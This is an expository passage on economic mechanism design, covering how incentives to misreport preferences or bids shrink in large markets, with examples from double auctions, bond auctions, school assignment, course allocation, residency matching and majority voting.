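When values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, F(b)/f(b) equals b, and the equation gives b = v·m/(m + 1), which is also the equilibrium bid. In general the equilibrium is harder to find because the other buyers also shade, but Satterthwaite and Williams prove that shading is of order 1/m in every equilibrium in which sellers are honest and all buyers use the same strategy.

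They conjectured, but could not prove, that the rate was the same for auctions that set the price between the two middle figures, where a trader on either side may influence the price and everybody misreports. Rustichini and colleagues confirmed this five years later, together with the 1/m² rate for the lost gains from trade.

Satterthwaite and Williams also computed the losses for small markets with uniformly distributed values. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that traders fail to realise. For comparison, it includes the best possible mechanism when values are private, and a rule that fixes the price at 0.5 in advance and draws lots if the numbers of willing buyers and sellers differ. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) study the best mechanism's convergence as a benchmark in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*.

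| Traders on each side (m) | Double auction | Best possible mechanism | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.75% | 0.69% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 0.42% | 0.39% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 0.25% | 13.5% |
| 12 | 0.18% | 0.17% | 12.6% |

With six traders on each side, each buyer understates his value by a seventh, yet the market loses less than one percent of the gains from trade. The loss is small because the trades that do not happen are those in which the buyer's value is only slightly above the seller's.

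The fixed price is exactly strategy-proof, like the fixed-proportion rules of Barberà and Jackson, but it performs far worse than the auction. It uses the reports only to identify who is willing to trade at 0.5, and the lottery can exclude the keenest buyer as easily as the most reluctant one. Rustichini and colleagues show that its losses shrink only at rate 1/√m. A mechanism with two prices reduces the losses to order 1/m, but the auction does better than both, even though everyone manipulates it a little. Eliminating manipulation entirely from a market of this kind is therefore likely to cause larger losses than the manipulation itself.

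Even in this simple market, the bound on misreporting depends on the smaller side when the numbers of buyers and sellers differ, so having many buyers does not make the bound tight if there are only two sellers. There is also always an equilibrium without trade, however many traders there are, in which all buyers bid 0 and all sellers ask 1. Nobody can gain by deviating alone, because a buyer who bids reasonably still faces only asks of 1, and a seller who asks reasonably still faces only bids of 0. A large market can therefore realize none of the gains from trade even though no individual can gain by changing her report.

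Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, exclude such trivial equilibria and relax nearly every other assumption. Traders may differ systematically from one another, want or own several units, and be present at random. Their values may be correlated, as long as each retains "a little independence". All nontrivial equilibria are then efficient in the limit, and the inefficiency disappears at a rate of 1/n^(2−α) for any α > 0, almost the rate from the simple model. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018), in *Price Discovery*, point out that this result is for large numbers of traders and comes without worked examples. They compute equilibria for correlated values and for cases where an item's value to one trader depends on what other traders know.

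### Tests in the laboratory

Cason and Friedman (1997), in *Price Formation in Single Call Markets*, tested the double-auction equilibrium with human subjects. In every period, they gave the subjects new random values and costs, collected one round of bids and offers, and set a single price. In some sessions, the subjects traded against computer players that followed the equilibrium strategy. Several of the theory's qualitative predictions held, especially in those sessions. But subjects misreported less than the equilibrium predicts, particularly once they had experience, and they responded less than it predicts to changes in the pricing rule.

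Martinelli, Wang and Zheng (2022), in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, analyse a clearing house to which each trader submits a price and a quantity. It charges buyers what they bid and pays sellers what they asked. If traders know one another's values, all Nash equilibria with trade are competitive as long as at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price. A seller who asks for more than the competitive price loses the sale to the other seller. The private-information models have no such threshold, because in a market of any size, a trader who is unsure of his rivals' values will risk losing a trade to get a slightly better price.

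Martinelli and colleagues ran markets of this minimal size, in which subjects knew their own values but not those of the other three. Half the designs satisfied the two-and-two condition, and the other half gave one seller monopoly power. They ran each design under both the clearing house and a continuous double auction, where traders can make and accept offers at any time. Without monopoly power, prices were mostly in the competitive range under both rules. The double auction converged to competitive outcomes, while the clearing house was less efficient but seemed to improve over time. With a monopolist, the double auction had higher prices, fewer trades and lower efficiency. Trade also fell in the clearing house, but prices seemed to return gradually to competitive levels, perhaps because the monopolist never learned enough about the buyers to exploit them.

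Martinelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and others in which trade was more efficient and behaviour more competitive with ten traders on each side than with two. They also report an earlier study by Cason and Friedman, with four buyers, four sellers and random values, in which inexperienced traders realised 88.4% of the possible gains on average. In the table's equilibrium, traders would realise about 98% at that size. The trading rules differed, so the comparison is rough, but beginners probably lose more through ordinary mistakes than through strategic misreporting.

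High efficiency is weak evidence that traders are honest or behave as price takers. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that simulated traders who make random bids and offers, constrained only to avoid losses, also reach high efficiency in a double auction. Cason and Friedman's comparison of bids with true values is more informative because it measures misreporting directly.

### Small in goods, large in information

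So far, traders have influenced the price only through the quantity they buy or sell. A trader can also influence it through what her behaviour reveals, as a wheat trader might if she alone knows that the harvest has failed. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* (McLean, Peck and Postlewaite, 2004) uses a small example to show when this second kind of influence disappears.

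There are two equally likely states of the world and two types of widget. A type 1 widget is worth 25 to consumers in state 1 and nothing in state 2. A type 2 widget is worth 10 in state 2 and nothing in state 1. Nobody observes the state, but each producer receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. Each then makes one widget, at no cost, and consumers see how many of each type are on the market. Consumers have plenty of money, so each widget sells for its expected value given what they infer from those numbers.

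Suppose there is a single producer and consumers expect her to follow her signal, making type 1 after signal 1 and type 2 after signal 2. If she receives signal 2 and makes a type 2 widget, consumers put the probability of state 2 at 0.8 and pay 8. If she makes a type 1 widget instead, they put the probability of state 1 at 0.8 and pay 0.8 × 25 = 20. She does better by misleading them, so there is no equilibrium in which a single producer follows her signal.

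With more producers, consumers have more evidence from other widgets, so a widget that contradicts its maker's signal shifts their beliefs less. Following signal 2 honestly earns 8 on average at every market size, because consumers' beliefs are right on average. The expected return from making type 1 after signal 2 falls as producers join, from 16.0 with two producers to 11.0 with four, 8.4 with six and 7.6 with seven. Honesty therefore earns more from seven producers onwards. In a very large market, the misleading widget earns only 5, which is 25 times the 0.2 probability that the producer's own signal was wrong. Producers with signal 1 have no reason to deviate at any market size, since honesty earns them 20 on average and a type 2 widget can never sell for more than 10.

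McLean and colleagues define an agent's informational size as how much her signal can change beliefs, given everyone else's signals. Replication reduces it because each new producer brings a new signal. In a market of a thousand producers, about 800 signals will typically agree, which makes consumers practically certain of the state. Each producer still has information that nobody else has, but one contrary signal makes no noticeable difference to what consumers believe.

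This need not hold for every possible set of signals. If 500 of 1,001 producers received signal 1 and 501 received signal 2, the evidence would almost cancel out, and a single producer who switched from type 2 to type 1 would raise the probability of state 1 from 0.2 to 0.8. With signals this accurate, the chance of such a near-tie is less than one in 10^90. A producer who must choose before she knows the other signals can ignore it, but one who learned of the near-tie could still manipulate the price. The result therefore limits only the gain she can expect before she learns the other signals.

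Having many producers also does not ensure that they reveal what they know. If the signals are correct with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, a producer with signal 2 in a very large market expects to earn 6 from a type 2 widget but 10 from a type 1 widget, because type 1 earns much more when it turns out to be the right type. She therefore ignores her signal, even though she can't expect to influence anyone. Whatever the signals' accuracy, there is also another equilibrium in which every producer makes type 1 regardless of her signal, so consumers learn nothing.

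How the economy grows also matters. Informational size shrinks in the widget market because the newcomers are informed. If a mining town gains a thousand landowners but still only one has had the ground tested, she remains as influential as she was among ten. In Tunca's model of a large industrial market, where buyers compete downstream, adding sellers can make all participants price takers in the limit, but adding buyers may not.

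## Strategy-proofness in the large

The theorems about finite markets each concern one trading rule, and each defines a small gain differently. Someone choosing between rules for selling bonds or assigning school places needs one test that applies to all of them. Exact strategy-proofness is usually too strict, because a rule fails if one participant can gain even slightly by lying under a single combination of everyone's preferences. For example, when students need several courses each, the only rules that are both strategy-proof and efficient are dictatorships, in which one student picks all her courses before the next picks any.

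In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2017) proposed a weaker test called SP-L. A rule passes if, in a large market, a participant who takes prices as given has no reason to lie. If the rule has no prices, the participant takes other statistics as given, such as the chance of getting into each school.

### The definition

Each of n participants has one of finitely many types, which determines her preferences, and reports a type to the mechanism. The mechanism is anonymous, so what she gets depends only on her own report and the distribution of all reports. Her utility lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on what others know or receive.

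When she reports, she does not know what the others will say. Suppose she believes that each of them draws a report independently from a distribution m. Her prospects from reporting t are then an average over every list r of reports the others might make:

φ_n(t, m) = Σ Pr(r | m) · Φ_n(t, r).

Here Φ_n(t, r) is what the mechanism gives her if she reports t and the others report r. Economists call φ_n the interim allocation function, because it describes her position when she knows her own type but not theirs. The function φ_∞(t, m) is the limit of φ_n(t, m) as n grows with m held fixed.

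A mechanism is SP-L if, for every true type t, every false report t′ and every distribution m with full support,

u_t[φ_∞(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φ_∞(t′, m)],

where u_t is the utility of a participant of type t. Full support means that every type has a positive probability. In terms of finite markets, for every such m and every epsilon above zero there is a size n₀ from which no lie gains more than epsilon. Azevedo and Budish call a mechanism that fails "manipulable in the large".

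In Aumann's continuum, a trader cannot affect the price because she has weight zero. Here the number of participants is finite, and her influence vanishes as the market grows because she doesn't know what the others will report. Her own report might still change the price in some cases, but these become rarer, and she cannot tell in advance which they are.

The others' reports can be correlated through shared circumstances. For example, a bidder may think that demand is strong with probability 0.3 and weak with probability 0.7, and that bids are independent in each case. If lying gains the bidder almost nothing when demand is strong and almost nothing when it is weak, it also gains almost nothing on average. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of shared circumstances.

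### Two ways to sell bonds

Suppose a treasury sells identical bonds to bidders who each want one. Each bidder values a bond at a whole number of dollars from 1 to 10, with every value equally likely, and there are 45 bonds for every 100 bidders. If the others bid honestly, about 50% of bids are at least $6 and about 40% are at least $7, so the highest price at which demand covers supply is $6. With a thousand bidders, the price is $6 in more than 99% of auctions.

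A bidder who values a bond at $10 gets a surplus of $4 by bidding honestly in a uniform-price auction where every winner pays $6. She has no reason to lie, because any other bid above $6 has the same result, a bid of exactly $6 wins only about half the time, and a lower bid almost certainly gets her nothing.

In a pay-as-bid auction, the same bidders win but each pays her own bid. An honest bid of $10 leaves her with no surplus, whereas a bid of $7 is almost as likely to win and would leave her with $3. This would still be true with a million bidders. She can gain from lying without any power over the price, as long as she knows roughly where it will be, which she can learn from past auctions.

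### Between two older tests

SP-L lies between two other relaxations of strategy-proofness. Approximate ex post strategy-proofness requires truthful reporting to be nearly optimal in a large market against every possible list of reports. Approximate Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility requires it to be nearly optimal only against the true distribution of reports, and assumes that everybody knows this distribution. SP-L requires truthful reporting to be nearly optimal against every distribution with full support, so it does not assume that participants know the true one.

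The uniform-price auction fails the ex post test. Suppose there are 2n bonds and n bidders, each of whom wants two bonds at up to $100 each. If everyone bids honestly, the price is $100 and nobody gets any surplus. If one bidder asks for only one bond, demand falls one short of supply and the price drops to zero, so she gets a bond worth $100 for free. As with Beth and the gloves, this manipulation works with any number of bidders but requires an exact balance between supply and demand.

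A little uncertainty about the other bidders' demand removes the incentive. Suppose there are a thousand bidders and each of the other 999 is equally likely to want one, two or three bonds. The probability that their total demand is exactly at the level where she can change the price is only about 1.5%. In about 49% of cases the price is zero whatever she does, and by asking for one bond she forgoes a second she could have had for free. Understating her demand therefore costs her about $48 on average.

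The uncertainty must concern something that affects the price. If a bidder knows that everybody else wants exactly two bonds, and is unsure only whether they would pay $100 or $200, she can still push the price from $100 to zero with high probability. Azevedo and Budish rule out these cases by requiring full support, arguing that real bidders rarely have such detailed information.

However, the required size n₀ can depend on the distribution. Suppose each of the other bidders has only a one-in-a-million chance of wanting anything other than two bonds at $100. This distribution can have full support, but in a market of a thousand bidders the manipulation would still work about 99.9% of the time. The auction passes because the rare bidders matter once the market is large enough, but in this case that requires a very large number of bidders.

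### Why envy-freeness is enough

Checking the definition directly would require computing the limit for every mechanism. Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if it is envy-free, meaning that no participant would prefer what another receives. Hammond had observed the connection between envy-freeness and strategy-proofness for continuum economies in 1979. The theorem for finite markets also gives a rate at which the gain from misreporting vanishes as the market grows.

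Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, split the gain from a lie into two parts. Let d stand for a possible distribution of all n reports, and let P(d | t) be its probability if the participant reports t. Write U(t, d) for her utility, judged by her true preferences, from what the mechanism gives to someone who reports t when the distribution is d. If her true type is t and she reports t′, her gain is

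Σ P(d | t′) U(t′, d) − Σ P(d | t) U(t, d).

Adding and subtracting Σ P(d | t) U(t′, d) turns this into

Σ P(d | t) [U(t′, d) − U(t, d)] + Σ [P(d | t′) − P(d | t)] U(t′, d).

The first sum measures envy. It is the gain from getting what a participant who reports t′ gets instead of what one who reports t gets, with the distribution of reports held fixed. In an envy-free mechanism, this gain is zero or negative if somebody else has reported t′. The probability that nobody else has reported t′ falls exponentially with n, so this case adds little to the sum when n is large.

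The second sum is what she gains by shifting the distribution. Since utility never exceeds 1, this sum is at most the total change in the probabilities P, and one report among n changes them by about 1/√n in total. The gain from lying is therefore at most a constant times n^(−1/2+ε), for any ε > 0.

In a uniform-price bond auction, everybody faces the same price and gets what she wants at that price, so nobody envies anyone else. In a pay-as-bid auction, an honest bidder who pays $10 envies one who got the same bond for $7. Her envy term is $3, and it does not shrink as the market grows.

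Some good mechanisms are envy-free except for envy caused by a lottery. In random serial dictatorship, participants draw lottery numbers and then take turns to choose an object. A participant may envy those who chose before her, but never those who chose after her. Azevedo and Budish call this property "envy-free but for tie breaking" and prove that it also implies SP-L, with a slower rate of n^(−1/4+ε).

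The slower rate comes from comparing all participants who report t with all who report t′. If the range of lottery numbers is divided into K equal intervals, each interval holds roughly 1/K of either group in a large market. By her own preferences, a t-participant in one interval does at least as well as any t′-participant in the interval below. Pairing each interval of t′-participants with the next better interval of t-participants therefore leaves only the luckiest 1/K of the t′-participants unpaired. Allowing for some unevenness in how the groups are spread across intervals, the average envy t-participants feel toward t′-participants is at most 3/K.

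A finer division gives a tighter bound, but the proof requires each group's share in an interval to be within 1/K² of 1/K. Chance alone makes these shares vary by about 1/√n, so K can grow only about as fast as the fourth root of n, and average envy falls accordingly.

Both rates are upper bounds. Random serial dictatorship is in fact exactly strategy-proof, so its true gain from lying is zero at every size.

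Every anonymous voting rule is trivially SP-L, because all voters get the same outcome and so none can envy another. This includes plurality rule, under which a supporter of a hopeless candidate does better to vote for the viable candidate she likes best whenever her vote changes the result. Her incentive to misreport vanishes only because her vote almost never changes the result. Azevedo and Budish therefore suggest a stricter version of SP-L in which, for every type, truthful reporting must also be strictly better than some lie against some distribution in the limit. Voting rules fail this version, while the market mechanisms pass it, because a bidder's own report still determines what she buys at the going price.

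### The Boston mechanism

The distinction between the two auctions can also arise without prices. Many cities have assigned school places by the Boston mechanism, in which students rank schools. Each school admits the students who ranked it first, by lottery if there are too many, then gives any remaining places to students who ranked it second, and so on.

*Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) gives an example with two schools, A and B, each with places for a sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students prefer A and one third prefer B. If all students report their preferences honestly, both schools fill up in the first round, so a second choice is worthless. The chance of admission is then (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 for students who rank A first and (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2 for those who rank B first.

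Suppose a student values a place at A at 10, a place at B at 8, and no place at 0. An honest list gives her 10/4 = 2.5 on average, while listing B first gives her 8/2 = 4. She cannot noticeably change the odds at either school, but she gains by responding to them. The same is true of every student who prefers A but values B more than half as much.

The probabilistic serial mechanism, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed, is SP-L. It treats each school's places as a stock of probability. From time 0, all students draw at the same speed from their favourite school that still has some left. In the example, two thirds of the students draw from A and empty it at time 1/4, when the others have used up half of B. Everybody then draws from B until it runs out at time 1/3. An honest student who prefers A gets a 1/4 chance of A and a 1/12 chance of B, which is worth 3.17 to the student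 in the example.

If she claims to prefer B, she draws from B the whole time and gets a 1/3 chance of it, worth 2.67. The lie changes only what she collects before time 1/4, when she takes shares of B instead of A, so it hurts anyone who prefers A, even slightly. The times when the schools run out act like prices, since each student has almost no effect on them but chooses freely within the limits they set. Fuhito Kojima and Mihai Manea proved that the mechanism becomes exactly strategy-proof in a large enough finite market.

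Azevedo and Budish classify the main mechanisms as follows.

| Task | Manipulable in the large | SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Selling identical units | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Assigning one object each | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial, pseudomarkets |
| Assigning several objects each | Harvard course draft, bidding points auction | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes |
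| Matching two sides | Priority matching | Deferred acceptance |
| Trading goods | | Walrasian mechanism, double auctions |

A pseudomarket gives participants budgets of imaginary money to buy probability shares of objects. Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes applies the same idea to whole course schedules, with slightly unequal budgets assigned by lottery. Priority matching takes every possible pair, multiplies the ranks the two give each other, and fills positions starting with the lowest product. If all employers are indifferent between applicants, it works just like the Boston mechanism.

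### Proxy agents

Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda, among others, have defended the Boston mechanism, pointing out that students do better in some of its equilibria than under the usual alternative. Listing a popular school is risky, so the students who do it tend to be those who want the school most. But to reach such an equilibrium, families need to know what other families want and work out how to respond.

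Azevedo and Budish show that a mechanism can work out students' strategic choices for them. In the example with two schools, suppose all students who prefer A value A at 10 and B at 8. In equilibrium, 5/9 of all students list A and 4/9 list B, and the chances of admission are 3/10 at A and 3/8 at B. Students who prefer A have no reason to switch, because listing either school gives them an expected value of 3 (10 × 3/10 = 8 × 3/8). Five in six of these students list A, and one in six lists B.

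The new mechanism asks students how much they value each school. It tallies the reports, computes the equilibrium for a population with exactly that distribution, and then plays the Boston mechanism on everyone's behalf. For a student who reports values of 10 and 8, it lists A with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6. In symbols, if t is the full list of reports, emp[t] its empirical distribution and σ* the equilibrium strategy, the proxy for student i plays

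σ*(t_i, emp[t]).

One report hardly changes the tally, so a student faces nearly the same odds whatever she reports. Her proxy makes the best choice given those odds and her reported preferences, so she has little to gain by lying. This holds even if the other students lie, because their proxies play the equilibrium for the preferences they reported and hers plays the best response to that. The revelation principle, the textbook way to turn an equilibrium into a mechanism in which honesty is optimal, does not guarantee this because the designer fixes the distribution of preferences in advance. If the reports do not match that distribution, honesty may stop being optimal.

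The construction works for any mechanism whose approximate Bayes–Nash equilibria produce outcomes that vary continuously with beliefs and reports. The tally always differs a little from the true distribution by chance, and if such a small difference could change the outcome completely, the proxies might produce something quite different from the original equilibrium. The Boston mechanism meets this condition, but auctions do not, because a small change in bids can make the price jump.

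For auctions and similar cases, Azevedo and Budish prove a weaker result, which requires that any jumps in the outcome be isolated. At a distribution where the outcome jumps, the new mechanism gives participants a mixture of the outcomes for nearby distributions. They also give counterexamples in which the construction fails altogether, but these are far from practical applications. Whether another construction would work there is an open question.

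A city might still prefer a simpler mechanism. Parents may not trust a computation they cannot follow, and giving schools numerical values, such as 10 for one and 8 for another, is harder than ranking them. Researchers also disagree on how much more students would gain than under a simpler mechanism.

### Evidence from the field

Azevedo and Budish collect evidence that participants misreport under every mechanism in the table's middle column. Ali Hortaçsu and David McAdams found considerable bid shading in pay-as-bid auctions of Turkish treasury bonds. Studies by Jakub Kastl and by Hortaçsu, Kastl and Allen Zhang found negligible shading in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. Milton Friedman had argued for uniform pricing because it lets ordinary investors take part without studying the market. Participation broadened after the US Treasury adopted uniform pricing in the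 1990s.

Shading does not necessarily cost the seller much. In *Auctions of Homogeneous Goods*, Pycia and Woodward make a case for pay-as-bid auctions. They prove that the equilibrium is unique, and they set out to explain the empirical finding that pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions raise roughly the same revenue. If the seller earns about as much despite shading, the case against pay-as-bid rests mainly on its effect on bidders who do not know how to shade.

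The Boston mechanism harms families who don't rank schools strategically. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that some Boston families gamed the mechanism by ranking a less popular school high. Others wasted their top choices on popular schools they had no chance of getting into, and some of their children were assigned to none of the schools they had listed.

Students at Harvard Business School submitted rankings of courses, which were then used to assign them one course each per round, in an order that reversed after each round. Suppose there are four courses, each with room for two thirds of the students, and every student needs two. A third of the students rank the courses A, B, C, D, another third B, A, C, D, and the rest A, C, D, B. Course A fills up in the first round, while B has places until late in the second. A student who prefers B does better to rank A first, because she then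 gets A and B, her two favourites, whereas an honest ranking would get her B and C.

Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon compared the rankings Harvard students submitted with their true preferences. Students often misreported, and some did so poorly. On average, students ended up worse off than if everybody had been honest or if everybody had misreported optimally.

Other business schools gave students points to bid on courses. Suppose a student has 900 points and likes three courses equally, and winning a place in each takes a bid of 600. If she bids honestly, putting 300 on each, she gets nothing, but she could get one course by bidding all 900 on it. Budish found that students sometimes got none of the courses they bid for.

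In 2013, the Wharton School replaced such a system with approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. According to an earlier version of *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016), better incentives played a key role in the decision. Administrators had worried about how easy the old system was to manipulate but did not mind that the new one was only SP-L. Wharton told students in the training manual, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)".

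This evidence is more convincing about the failures than about the successes. Azevedo and Budish themselves call the record of SP-L mechanisms positive but incomplete. In labour markets, stability could also explain the evidence. A matching is stable if no employer and applicant would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Alvin Roth documented that clearinghouses with priority matching tended to collapse while those with deferred acceptance survived, and he attributed the difference to stability. Deferred acceptance is both stable and SP-L, and priority matching is neither, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two properties.

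Good incentives do not guarantee honesty either. Alex Rees-Jones surveyed medical graduates in the US residency match, where applicants can never gain by lying about their preferences, and found that some had done so anyway, partly because they misunderstood how the match worked.

### Matching markets and rejection chains

In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, every student first applies to her favourite college. Each college provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a college may drop a student it has kept to make room for one it prefers. The process ends when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, and no student can gain by misreporting her preferences.

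Colleges can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Carla prefers college 1 and David prefers college 2, but college 1 prefers David and college 2 prefers Carla. Each student applies to their favourite and gets in. If college 1 instead falsely declares Carla unacceptable, she applies to college 2, which drops David to make room for her. David then applies to college 1, which admits him and so gets the student it prefers.

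Economists call such a sequence a rejection chain. The college gains only if the chain leads a better student to apply to it. In a large market, Carla's next choice is likely to be another college, and many colleges have vacant places. If she takes one of those places, nobody else has to move, and college 1 is left with an empty place.

Colleges can also understate how many places they have. New York City's deputy chancellor of schools described schools that had room for 100 new pupils but declared only 40 places and filled the other 60 outside the system. This happened under an earlier, unstable mechanism, but understating capacity can also benefit a college under deferred acceptance.

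Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, proved that whatever a college can achieve by reordering its list or understating its number of places, it can do at least as well by striking some students off its true list. In their example, a college with three places and five possible students has 975 possible reports, but only 32 of them just strike students off the true list. To find out whether a college can gain by misreporting, one therefore only has to follow the rejection chains that begin when it turns students away.

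In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, Roth and Peranson (1999) had already measured the scope for manipulation in the US residency match. The match then used an algorithm in which hospital programs made the proposals, and Roth and Peranson designed one in which applicants did. They ran both algorithms on the lists participants submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Between 14 and 21 applicants a year, about 0.1%, got a different result, as did about 0.5% of programs.

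This comparison indicates how many applicants could gain by lying. In a simple matching market, an applicant can profit from a false list under the program-proposing algorithm only if the applicant-proposing algorithm would have given her a different match. The residency market is more complicated, partly because some couples want jobs in the same city, but further tests by Roth and Peranson suggested that the simple theory was a good approximation. They also found, as Kojima and Pathak report, that less than 1% of the 3,000 to 4,000 programs could have gained by shortening their lists or hiding positions. All these figures depend on the assumption that the submitted lists were honest. The stakes may still be high for the few affected, whose match might determine whether they live in Seattle or Miami.

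Few participants in the residency market can gain by manipulation because applicants list only the few programs that interviewed them, typically about 15. Roth and Peranson conjectured that with short lists, the share of participants who can manipulate goes to zero as the market grows. Immorlica and Mahdian (2003), in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, proved this for markets in which each employer has one position. In their model, each applicant lists a fixed number of employers drawn at random, with some employers more popular than others. As the market grows, the share of participants who have different partners in different stable matchings goes to zero, and in such a market only those participants could gain by lying.

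Kojima and Pathak extended the result to colleges with several places and to every kind of misreport. The expected share of colleges that can gain by misreporting when all others are honest goes to zero, even if each college knows everybody's preferences. The theorem requires that students' lists stay short, colleges stay small, the number of students does not outgrow the number of colleges, and colleges find every student acceptable.

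A vanishing share of colleges can still include the most important ones. Kojima and Pathak construct a market in which two colleges are so popular that each has a one-third chance of coming first on any student's list, however many others there are. If two particular students are in the position of Carla and David, the probability that their lists make the manipulation work is (1/6) × (1/6) = 1/36, regardless of the number of colleges. Honesty by everyone is therefore not an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for small epsilon, although almost every college has nothing to gain from lying.

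Honesty becomes an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if the market is also "sufficiently thick", meaning that the expected number of reasonably popular colleges with vacancies grows without limit. This happens, for example, if all colleges are equally popular. In such a market, a student rejected by a top college is likely to find a place she likes elsewhere.

Azevedo and Budish classify deferred acceptance as SP-L without any such condition, but their model has a fixed number of types, so as the market grows, each college gains more competitors that students consider equally good. Kojima and Pathak's popular colleges have no such competitors, so SP-L by itself does not rule out market power for a college like Harvard.

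Short lists matter because they leave vacancies in which rejection chains can end. If students find every college acceptable and the two sides are equal in number, there may be no vacancies, and the result is known to fail. An imbalance between the sides can take the place of short lists. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* traces chains in a market with more women than men. A chain stops when a man proposes to an unmatched woman, so the woman who started it by rejecting her partner does not get a better partner.

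### How large is large

Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that a designer can rarely judge from convergence rates whether a thousand participants are enough. The rates leave out the constant, which can be large. Even with a constant of 1, and ignoring the ε in the exponent, the bound falls to 1% of the utility range only at 10,000 participants for envy-free mechanisms, and only at 100 million for mechanisms with tie-breaking lotteries.

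The matching theorems have the same problem. Suppose there are n employers with one position each and n applicants, and each applicant lists k employers chosen uniformly at random. The probability that a given employer has more than one stable partner is at most (e^(k+1) + k²)/n. If applicants list three employers, this bound is 0.6% in a market of 10,000. If they list 15, as in the residency match, the numerator is almost nine million, so for 4,000 programs the bound is far above 1 and tells us nothing. The evidence that few programs can manipulate the residency match comes instead from Roth and Peranson's computation with actual lists.

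Double auctions are a rare case in which theory gives a usable number for how many traders are enough. For example, six on each side suffice when values are uniformly distributed. For most other mechanisms, a designer has to simulate the market or examine data from a similar one.

The number of participants can also be a poor guide to each one's influence if some are much bigger than others. In US Treasury auctions in the 1990s, the top five bidders typically bought nearly half of an issue. Baisa and Burkett, in *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder*, model an auction with one big bidder and a continuum of tiny ones. The tiny bidders shade their bids under pay-as-bid pricing but not under uniform pricing, as the SP-L classification predicts. But any serious bid by the big bidder sets the clearing price in both formats, however many tiny bidders there are.

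## How much influence one participant can have on a collective outcome

Azevedo and Budish's bound for envy-free mechanisms relies on the fact that one report among n changes the outcome probabilities by about 1/√n. The same limit applies to one person's influence on votes, public projects and many other collective decisions. This limit is easiest to derive from a majority vote.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

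Suppose an odd number n of people vote yes or no, and each of them flips a fair coin to decide. A voter is pivotal if the other n − 1 votes are tied, because only then does her vote change the result. The probability of a tie is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n−1) ≈ √(2/(πn)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 8% with 101 voters and 0.8% with 10,001, so a hundred times as many voters make the chance only ten times smaller. The reason is that the number of yes votes typically strays from one half by an amount of order √n. The likely results therefore cover a range of order √n, and the tie is one of them.

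If the coin is biased and each person votes yes with probability p, the chance of a tie is the fair-coin figure multiplied by

(4p(1 − p))^((n−1)/2).

The number in the outer brackets equals 1 when p is 1/2 and is smaller for every other p, so any bias makes the chance fall exponentially as n grows.

| Probability of a yes vote | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 0.80% |
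| 51% | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.11% |
| 55% | 4.8% | 0.017% | about 10^−24 |
| 60% | 1.0% | about 10^−11 | about 10^−91 |

Condorcet's jury theorem says that if each voter independently favours one candidate with a fixed probability above 1/2, that candidate's chance of winning a majority vote tends to 1 as the electorate grows. In a large electorate, one voter is therefore very unlikely to change the result. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) extends the theorem to other voting rules.

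Voters rarely know the probability p that each of the others votes yes. If a voter thinks every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then every possible number of yes votes among the others is also equally likely, and the others tie with probability 1/n, where n is the total number of voters. With 10,001 voters, that is about 0.01%, which is far lower than if p were known to be 50% but enormously higher than if p were known to be 55%.

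### A limit for every rule

Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, distinguish the probability that a player decides the outcome from the amount by which she can change its expected value before she knows what the others do. The two are equal in a majority vote with independent voters, but not under a rule that passes a motion if the number of yes votes is odd. Under that rule, changing any one vote always changes the result. But if the others flip fair coins, a voter cannot tell which vote would help her side, and the motion passes with probability 1/2 however she votes.

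Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000), in *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence*, define a player's influence as the change that player can make in the expected value of the collective outcome. They prove that when the types or actions of the n players are noisy, the number of players whose influence exceeds a given level has an upper bound that does not depend on n, and average influence is at most on the order of 1/√n. These bounds hold for all mechanisms, and majority rule attains them.

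The argument is short when every player's input is a fair coin flip. Let X_i be 1 if player i says yes and −1 if she says no, and let f be the resulting probability, between 0 and 1, that a project goes ahead. Player i's influence v_i is the difference her input makes to the expected value of f, so the average of f·X_i is v_i/2. If someone's yes makes the project less likely, swap her labels so that v_i is positive. Let S be the sum of all the X_i. Then

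v_1 + … + v_n = 2E[f·S] = E[(2f − 1)·S] ≤ E|S| ≤ √n.

The second step holds because S has mean zero, and the third because 2f − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by n shows that average influence is at most 1/√n.

Majority rule sets 2f − 1 to 1 when S is positive and to −1 when S is negative, so (2f − 1)·S equals |S|, and no other rule can give players more influence on average. For large n, E|S| is about √(2n/π), and dividing this by n again gives the pivotal probability √(2/(πn)).

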